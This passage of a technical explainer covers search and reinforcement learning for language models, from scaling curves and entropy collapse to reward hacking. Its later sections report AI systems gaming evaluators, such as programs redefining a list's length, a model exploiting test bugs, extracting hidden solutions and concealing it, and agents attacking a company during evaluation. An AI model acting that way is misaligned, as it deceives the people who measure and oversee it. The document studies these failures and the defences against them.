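For reinforcement learning on language models, nobody can derive a running time from the scorer, so researchers fit curves to training runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to do this. They describe the pass rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* as

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

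*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* = 1.7, the model has made 76% of the gain at twice *C*_mid, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times.

Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. A curve fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of *A* = 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data and 0.74 when the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment suggest an error of about ±0.02 in *A*.

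This ceiling depends on the training recipe and is weak evidence of the best score a model could reach. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a short trial would have favoured smaller batches and shorter answers. Other choices mostly changed the speed. Results were similar whether GRPO's advantages were divided by the standard deviation of each group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all.

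The early part of a run often doesn't show whether there is a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the sigmoid with a *log-linear* curve, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points indefinitely. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the run using only mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run using mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

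This ambiguity arises because the sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint when compute is on a logarithmic scale. With *B* = 1.7, the tangent line at the midpoint predicts 79% of the total gain at twice *C*_mid, close to the sigmoid's 76%. At four times *C*_mid it predicts 109%, above the ceiling. Cheng and colleagues prove that both formulas approximate a simplified model of training over a limited range, so a good fit to either one is weak evidence about what happens beyond that range.

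Results on the mathematics benchmarks followed the fitted curves well, but results on coding and planning did not. Khatri and colleagues had tested their curves mainly on problems like those in training, so their accurate forecast for 100,000 GPU-hours doesn't show that abilities outside the training task will improve as predictably.

### No free lunch

The running times above might suggest that some search methods are simply better than others. The *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, sets a limit on such claims. Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and consider every possible scorer, meaning every way of assigning a score to each candidate. Let *a* and *b* be any two search methods that never score the same candidate twice. For any number of evaluations *m* and any sequence of scores *y*₁, …, *y*_m,

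Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*_m | *f*, *a*) = Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*_m | *f*, *b*),

where both sums run over all possible scorers *f*. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores a method has seen, such as the best one so far, therefore has the same average for both methods.

With three candidates, X, Y and Z, and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible scorers. One method tries X and then Y. Another tries X, then Y if X scored 1 or Z if X scored 0. Each method finds a candidate that scores 1 within two tries for six of the eight scorers. The second method uses X's score to choose its next candidate, but this doesn't help, because across all eight scorers the score of X carries no information about the scores of Y or Z.

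The scorers in real problems are not a random sample of all possible scorers. For eight-bit strings with scores from 0 to 8, there are 9²⁵⁶ scorers, or about 10²⁴⁴, and almost all of them assign scores with no pattern. A scorer that someone can write as a short program usually gives related scores to similar candidates, which makes mutation effective. The (1+1) algorithm can therefore find the string of 100 ones in about 1,250 evaluations instead of 10³⁰.

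Later work showed that, for a smaller set of equally likely scorers, the equality holds exactly when every reshuffling of a scorer's scores among the candidates gives a scorer that is also in the set. A set containing the scorer that counts ones meets this condition only if it also contains every scrambled version of that scorer, including versions in which a string's score is unrelated to its number of ones. Very few practical families of problems include all of these.

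The theorem also ignores the computation needed to choose each candidate, and it excludes repeated evaluations, which genetic algorithms make often. Averaged over all scorers, a genetic algorithm that rescores copies does worse than going through the candidates in a fixed order. Its advantage on a real task must come from how well its variation operator suits the scorer. Bit flips work well when each bit contributes separately to the score, and a language model's edits work well when good programs resemble those in its training data.

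## Why a search stalls before reaching a good solution

A search has stalled when its best score stops rising while still well below the best achievable score. Stalls have several causes, which need different remedies. For example, a larger mutation can move a search out of a local optimum, but it doesn't reduce noise in the scores.

| Cause | What it looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost diversity | The candidates are nearly identical | Count the positions at which 95% of the population have the same value |
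| Local optimum | Small changes lower the score | Score many small mutations of the best candidate |
| Plateau | Small changes leave the score exactly the same | Look at the spread of scores in each round |
| Deception | Scores rise as candidates move away from the best solution | On a small version with a known answer, compare scores with distance from the answer |
| Noise | The ranking changes from test to test, or one old record stands for a long time | Score the same candidate several times |

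### Lost diversity

Premature convergence is the loss of variety in a population before it has found a good solution, which leaves the search dependent on mutation. Strong selection can cause it by shortening the takeover time, and so can chance. If each candidate copies a randomly chosen parent, variety at a position that doesn't affect the score halves in about 69 generations with 100 candidates and about seven with ten. A value lost this way may matter later, when other positions have changed.

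A larger population slows the loss of variety but requires more evaluations per generation. An island model keeps the same total number of candidates but divides them into separate groups. With ten islands of ten candidates, each island loses variety quickly, but the islands don't all lose the same values. If a position starts out evenly split between two values and doesn't affect the score, the chance that all ten islands settle on the same value is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Occasionally exchanging candidates between islands lets crossover combine the values that different islands have kept. However, each island searches with only a tenth of the candidates, and frequent exchanges turn the islands back into one population.

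### Local optima and deceptive scores

A local optimum scores higher than every nearby candidate but lower than the best solution elsewhere. A search that accepts only improvements can leave it only through a mutation large enough to skip the lower-scoring candidates in between, as on the Jump functions. The simplest remedy is to restart from a new random candidate. If one start in eight leads to the best solution, ten starts have a 74% chance of finding it but take ten times as much computation as a single run.

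Restarts work badly if the score leads most starting points the wrong way. A scorer that does this is *deceptive*. For example, take strings of four bits, where 1111 scores 5 and every other string scores its number of zeros:

| Ones in the string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Number of such strings | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the search starts at 0011, flips one random bit at a time and keeps only improvements. It moves to a string with a single one, such as 0001, and then to 0000. It stops there because every single flip lowers the score from 4 to 3. The best string, 1111, is four flips away. The search reaches 1111 only if it starts there, or if it starts at a string with three ones and flips the zero first. For a random starting string, the chance of this is 1/16 + 4/16 × 1/4 = 1/8.

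Average fitness over many strings is misleading too, because it favors strings that start with 0s even though 1111 is the best string. Strings that begin with 0 average 2.5, while those that begin with 1 average 2.125. Strings that begin with 000 average 3.5, compared with 3 for those that begin with 111. A search that follows this feedback to 0000 has a 1 in 256 chance of producing 1111 with each mutation, if each bit flips a quarter of the time. Drawing a string at random has a 1 in 16 chance, so the search would do better here without feedback.

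Ten of these blocks in a row make a 40-bit string. The single-flip search now gets every block right from only about one start in a billion, so restarting doesn't help. If all the blocks have reached 0000, mutation at the usual rate of 1/40 per bit corrects a given block without changing anything else about once in 6.4 million attempts.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

One response to deception is to stop selecting candidates by their score. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed *novelty search*, which instead selects candidates whose behaviour differs most from the behaviour found so far. In 2011 they reported testing it on simulated robots in a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into dead ends, much as in Mitchell's example. Selecting robots by how close they ended up to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting those that ended up in new places solved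 it in 39. But when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search rarely succeeded either, because the robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze.

*Quality-diversity* methods look for many different candidates, each good for its kind. MAP-Elites, the grid in AlphaEvolve's archive, is one of them. Consider a 20-bit version of the deceptive function, where the string of all ones scores 21 and every other string scores its number of zeros. The grid has one cell for each possible number of ones. The search starts with the string of all zeros, and in each round it picks a filled cell at random and flips one random bit of the string there. A string with a single one scores lower than its parent, but the search keeps it because it belongs in a different cell. The search reaches the string of all ones after about 1,100 evaluations on average, compared with about a million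 for independent sampling.

This works because the number of ones happens to mark out a path to the solution. If the grid sorted strings by their first bit, it would hold only the string of all zeros and the best string beginning with 1, which has 19 zeros, and the search would stall. The designer therefore needs some idea of which features matter, and can't include them all because six features with ten divisions each make a million cells.

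### Plateaus

On a plateau, candidates have equal scores, so selection cannot favor one over another. A search can still drift across the plateau if it accepts candidates that score the same as their parent. Suppose a program will pass no further tests until two faults are fixed, and each edit has a 1% chance of fixing each one. A search that accepts equal scores can fix the faults one at a time, in about 150 attempts if no edit undoes the first repair. A search that accepts only higher scores must fix both in a single edit, which takes about 10,000 attempts.

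A finer score can remove the plateau, as the distance-based score did for AlphaEvolve's cylinders. It can also introduce deception, since the program that earns the most partial credit may be impossible to extend into a complete solution.

When GRPO stalls because every answer in a group fails, training on easier problems first can help. If this raises the model's chance of solving a hard problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of eight-answer groups with at least one success rises from under 1% to about a third. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for ordering the training problems this way, which requires a supply of problems of graded difficulty.

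### Noise that hides improvement

When scores are noisy, a search can produce better candidates but rank them below worse ones. If one script answers 55% of questions correctly and another 50%, and each is tested on 30 questions, the worse script scores higher about 30% of the time and ties another 10%. With 1,000 questions each, the worse script scores higher only about 1% of the time, but the test takes over thirty times as much computation.

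When a search uses elitism, a candidate whose score was inflated by luck can also block better ones. The winner of the earlier 100 noisy candidates had a measured score of about 3.55 but a true quality of 1.77. A new candidate with a true quality of 2.5 would beat that score only about 15% of the time. The searches for mathematics scripts by Gideoni and colleagues picked their winners partly by luck, and each score averaged only three passes through the questions. Retesting the leaders takes less computation than any other remedy.

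### Language-model edits without selection

When a language model makes the mutations, variety can disappear even without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models edit a program 300 times in succession and accepted every valid edit. The programs steer an agent around a grid, using a small language with commands such as IF, WHILE and TURN_LEFT. The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct *skeletons*, which keep a program's control structure but leave out details such as which way to turn.

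The first experiment ran Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction on each of three starting programs, for 150 chains of edits. The model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs in 71% of the chains and fewer than 20 skeletons in 87%. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. A classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons.

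Small differences in an instruction's wording had large effects on the number of distinct programs found. From the smallest starting program, five instructions that asked for slight or minor changes each led to only four distinct programs, while asking for "minor but meaningful modifications" led to 41. The most productive instruction asked for "exploratory modifications". Over 30 repeats from the medium-sized program, it averaged 269 programs and 140 skeletons, about as many as classical mutation. But in the first experiment, a chain with the same instruction and starting program reached only 162 programs and 86 skeletons, so the result of a single chain can be misleading.

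The comparison of models used one chain for each of four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, the maximum possible, with 225 skeletons. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both explored more with reasoning turned on. The gap between the extremes is too large to be chance, but with so few chains, the order of the models between them is uncertain.

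The comparison with classical mutation probably exaggerates the structural difference. Classical mutation replaces a whole branch, which usually changes the skeleton, while asking the model for a small change encourages it to alter a detail. Even a random operator would never leave its first skeleton if it changed only details. The repeated programs are stronger evidence of a bias, because random small edits would be unlikely to keep producing the same four programs for 300 steps.

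It is still unclear how much this bias slows a real search. Selection changes which programs the model sees, and prompts in systems such as AlphaEvolve include several programs from an archive. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection might push the model out of its habitual structures or might only mask the convergence. They tested a single small language and ignored what the programs did, so programs with similar structures may still have behaved differently. Oved and colleagues' results on the Heilbronn problem show that repeated editing under selection can keep improving a program for a long time. Someone setting up a search can first compare instructions by running a few chains without selection, which takes little compute.

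### Falling entropy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a uniform population is a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. The usual measure is *entropy*,

H = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible next token, averaged over the positions in the model's answers. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. As entropy approaches zero, the answers in a group become alike, and their rewards give the trainer little to compare.

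Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The relationship between accuracy *R* and entropy fitted the curve

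*R* = −*a*e^H + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.55, for example, accuracy is 30% at an entropy of 0.5, 38% at 0.1, and 40% at zero. The last figure, *b* − *a*, is the ceiling. After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted accuracy 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

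Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces choices that were already likely. If a model picks the right one of two tokens 90% of the time and training raises this to 95%, entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.20. If the right token starts at 10% and rises to 20%, entropy increases from 0.33 to 0.50. Cui and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the change in entropy for a given context is

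ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA),

where η is the learning rate, π is a token's probability and A is its advantage. In their runs the covariance stayed mostly positive, since the model's likely choices were usually good ones. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main drivers of the collapse. The same thing happens in everyday use: *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

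The fitted curve doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau, because training changes both quantities at once. Keeping entropy high was not enough to improve accuracy. Cui and colleagues tried the standard remedy, an entropy bonus. A weight of 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable but did not beat the other methods. A KL penalty also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

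Their own remedies target the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. Each affects at most 0.2% of tokens. The table compares them with Clip-Higher, an earlier method that raises GRPO's upper clipping limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, on seven sets of mathematics problems.

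| Model | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov added about 15 points on two sets of competition problems, which accounted for most of the larger model's gain. The ceiling in the fitted curve therefore applies to runs without such measures. Khatri and colleagues also raised their ceiling by changing the training recipe. But the settings need care, and Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the level of entropy they maintained and accuracy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which entropy grows so high that noise overwhelms the learning signal. It also reports that Clip-Higher prevents entropy collapse, but that training can still stall later.

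### New abilities or better odds

If training mostly reinforces likely answers, it may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on Pass@K, the share of problems a model solves at least once in K attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

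A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Its Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while its Pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues checked several other explanations. Of the 25 hardest solvable problems in one set, the base model solved 24 by valid reasoning at least once, so lucky guesses were not the main explanation. Sampling the trained model more randomly, to match the base model's entropy, helped only slightly, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Adding a KL penalty left Pass@1 about the same and made Pass@128 much worse. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions raised accuracy at every number of attempts.

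The main reply is that longer or better-targeted training extends what a model can solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued this in *ProRL* (2025), after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems, so the total didn't show the gains. Updating the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers had failed at the start of training raised its Pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. However, a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so some of the newly solved problems may have been solvable before training.

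Evidence from inside the models is also divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two findings concern different features, so both could be right.

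*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, suggests that training sharpens skills where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how sharpening could itself make new problems solvable. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. In a test with 256 attempts, the problem would almost certainly appear unsolvable before training and solvable afterwards, even though the model could already do every step.

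## Candidates that raise the score without doing the task

A search can reach a very high score with a candidate that doesn't do the task. This is harder to notice than a stalled search, where the low score shows that something is wrong. Such candidates may be extremely rare, but a search can still find them because it tries many candidates, keeps whichever score highest and builds on them.

A scorer's accuracy on random candidates is a poor guide to its accuracy on the top-scoring ones. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives full marks to 1 useless candidate in 10,000, while 1 candidate in 100,000 really deserves them. A designer who tested the scorer on 1,000 random candidates would have a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake. But among 100,000 candidates, about ten useless ones and one good one will get full marks. Selection then copies the useless ones too, as it did with the program that scheduled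 only 3 of 300 transactions.

### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. Lehman and colleagues picked these from a larger set of submissions, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. They note that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the designer wanted.

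In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks that could move over land, such as by walking. He scored each creature on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature collapse from its initial stance before the measurement began.

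Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were towers that stood still. He then scored each creature by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Scores improved almost tenfold, but the best creatures still didn't jump. They had a heavy head on a long pole, and as the head fell, the foot of the pole swung up.

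GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When the tests for a faulty sorting program checked whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing to be out of order. In another experiment, the scorer compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scorer gave perfect marks to that candidate and to others that were still broken.

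In 1997, Robert Feldt wanted control software that would bring aircraft to a quick but gentle stop on an aircraft carrier. The scorer ran a simulation and rewarded low forces on the aircraft, its hook, the cable and the pilot. The search almost immediately found programs with nearly perfect scores. These programs braked so violently that the force was too large for the simulator to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero.

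These faults need different repairs. Feldt's scorer was meant to measure the right quantity but calculated it wrongly, so correcting the arithmetic would be enough. Sims's simulator correctly calculated the speed of a falling body, but the mistake was treating average speed as a measure of walking. A designer can prevent the file deletions by keeping the scorer's data where candidates can't change it.

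### How quality can fall as the score rises

Overoptimisation can occur even if a reward model is almost always right. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores almost all of them correctly, but it gives an enormous score to 1 in 1,000, and these are only of average quality. The table shows the results of best-of-*n* sampling with this reward model.

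| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner is an overrated answer | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The winner's measured score rises all the way down the table, while its true quality peaks and then falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and later fell.

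They expressed the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n*, the curve is

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

R is the gain over the original model. α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy, and a larger β brings the decline on sooner. For best-of-*n*, the divergence follows directly from the number of answers:

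D_KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, or about 147 answers, with a gain of 1. The gain falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000. In general, best-of-*n* peaks at half the distance at which its whole gain is lost, and reinforcement learning peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, of the corresponding distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exact close to the original model, because its slope at *d* = 0 is infinite.

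Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

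Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, adding more candidates would raise the winner's true quality as well as its measured score. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise both follow bell curves, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must have errors of another kind, such as the rare but very large ones in the table.

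### Later work on overoptimisation

Some methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of a gold score. Such training can exploit answer length, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

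Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on more comparisons allowed better results, but they had no clear formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A proportion *p* of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the average gain can't exceed

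σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The limit is the smaller of two bounds. The first depends on the distance from the original model. A policy that stays within a divergence of *K* can shift its choices towards better answers by at most σ√(2*K*), which agrees with the square-root rise at the start of the 2022 curves. The second depends on the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can't do better than pick the best of those. The expected maximum of 2*pM* draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2*pM*.

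With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 1%, the logarithm is about 8.7. The limit is then 4.2σ, and divergence beyond 8.7 can't raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 4.7σ, a 12% increase. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the permitted divergence in line with ln(*pM*), since permitting less wastes data and permitting more risks overoptimisation.

Tests of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and held for different proxy sizes and with noisy labels. But it only gives a limit on the possible gain. It levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it can help estimate when to stop, but not how much quality a model loses by continuing. The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic, because a reward model is useful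 when it can judge answers that nobody has compared. The proportion *p* allows for this only roughly.

Both sets of experiments used a large reward model as the standard of quality. They show how far a small model's judgments can diverge from a large one's under optimisation, but people might disagree with both models.

### Exploits in recent searches

In program search, a language model can write exploits that random mutation would be unlikely to produce. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluators, but its programs could still exploit them. One user found that a program had defined a new kind of list and redefined its length, so an evaluator that checked the length would get whatever number the program specified. Another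 user said that a search that seemed to be doing well often turned out to be "cheating". Georgiev and colleagues also saw searches exploit the mistakes of cheap language models used in the evaluation.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design *probes* that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The search generated and scored about 2,500 designs, and closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and the best probe performance. However, the score that guided the search improved more than the test results. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early progress came from selecting lucky training runs, and they reduced this effect by training each design several times.

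Their results also show that performance can get worse on aims that a score omits. The search's score left out jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless long prompts. The final design had a weighted test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the standard version of the starting design. But it missed 11.3% of a set of existing jailbreaks, up from 2.4%, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts, up from zero. It did better on newly generated jailbreaks, missing 28% instead of 43%.

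In a separate search for prompts that evade the probes, the evaluator counted a missing response as a success, and AlphaEvolve began to produce prompts so long that they crashed the servers. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by counting missing responses as failures.

Exploits can also make it impossible to measure what a model can do. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the human working time required for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours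 when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable.

The two figures are so far apart partly because the higher one is an extrapolation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. If a model passes most of even the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time must be longer than any in the set. The lower figure may be too low because it treats every attempt that involved cheating as evidence that the model couldn't do the task, although it might have done some of those tasks honestly.

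*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, August 2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

### Recalculating the score and testing on hidden cases

A scorer is safer if it accepts only a candidate's result and calculates everything else itself. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a program that proposes the centres of equal circles. The evaluator rejects anything not in the expected format and calculates the radius itself. This stops programs from reporting false scores, and a strict format check would also reject a list with a redefined length. But repeating a faulty calculation gives the same wrong result. Feldt's simulator would have returned zero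 force every time. The 2026 paper therefore leaves it to mathematicians to design a score that reflects the mathematics they care about.

Hidden test cases catch programs that have memorised the visible answers or work only on the visible inputs. They don't help if they share a fault with the visible tests. GenProg's empty list, for example, would pass any number of hidden tests that check only whether the output is sorted. Hidden tests can also miss rare failures, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. The cases must also stay hidden, which is difficult if a model can search the test environment for the solutions.

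Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a short search and tracking measures that it doesn't optimise. If these measures lag behind the score, the designer can find out why, correct the evaluator and run a longer search. But a designer who repeats this many times is also choosing evaluators by their results on the extra measures, and eventually needs to replace those measures with new ones.

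### Reviewing the programs

Another defence is to have a second AI agent read each program and remove suspicious ones before they can become parents. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested this on packing 26 circles in a square, where the best known sum of the radii is about 2.636. Without a reviewer, searches with GPT-5.2-codex recorded scores above 10¹⁰. The table compares the best valid scores with and without review, after a simple rule discarded all scores above 3 from the runs without a reviewer. Some of the searches could also consult a database of past attempts.

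| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score, with review | Best valid score, without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

In Ishibashi and colleagues' table, the best valid score with review was never higher than without it, so the table doesn't support their conclusion that review improved the search with the stronger model. Review also used part of the fixed token budget. With GPT-5.2-codex and no database, the search produced 338 programs with review and 452 without it. With the weaker model, the reviewer used tokens but flagged nothing.

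The paper also concludes that more capable models exploit scorers more often. The results fit that claim, but they come from two models on one task, with two runs per configuration. The percentages are the judgments of the reviewing agent, which used the weaker model, so they may include false alarms and miss some exploits.

The simple rule worked well here because a score of 10¹⁰ is obviously impossible for circles in a unit square. A false score of 2.64 would have passed the same rule and looked like a new record. Review is therefore more useful when nobody knows the highest possible score, or when an exploit gives a plausible result.

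AlphaEvolve's interface uses a reviewing agent to check the evaluator for known weaknesses before a search begins. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the agent caught common problems, but that exploits still appeared during the searches. *EPOCH* (2026) sets rules for the evidence a candidate needs before a search can keep it as a discovery. It also keeps rejected lines of search available, which limits the harm from a wrong rejection. But the evidence comes from validators designed for each field, so a faulty validator can still let a false discovery through.

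### Limiting the distance

A KL penalty can prevent exploits that the original model would almost never have produced, such as the meaningless symbols in the conciseness experiment. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence from the original model, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score about the same. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

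Divergence is also an imperfect measure of harm. Suppose that on one prompt in 1,000, the original model gave a dangerous answer 0.1% of the time. The new model always gives that answer and is otherwise unchanged. The divergence on that prompt is 6.9, but the average is only 0.007, so a typical penalty would hardly discourage the change. A harmless change in style, however, can produce a large divergence. A strict limit can therefore block useful changes and still allow a rare, serious fault.

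### Selecting against detection

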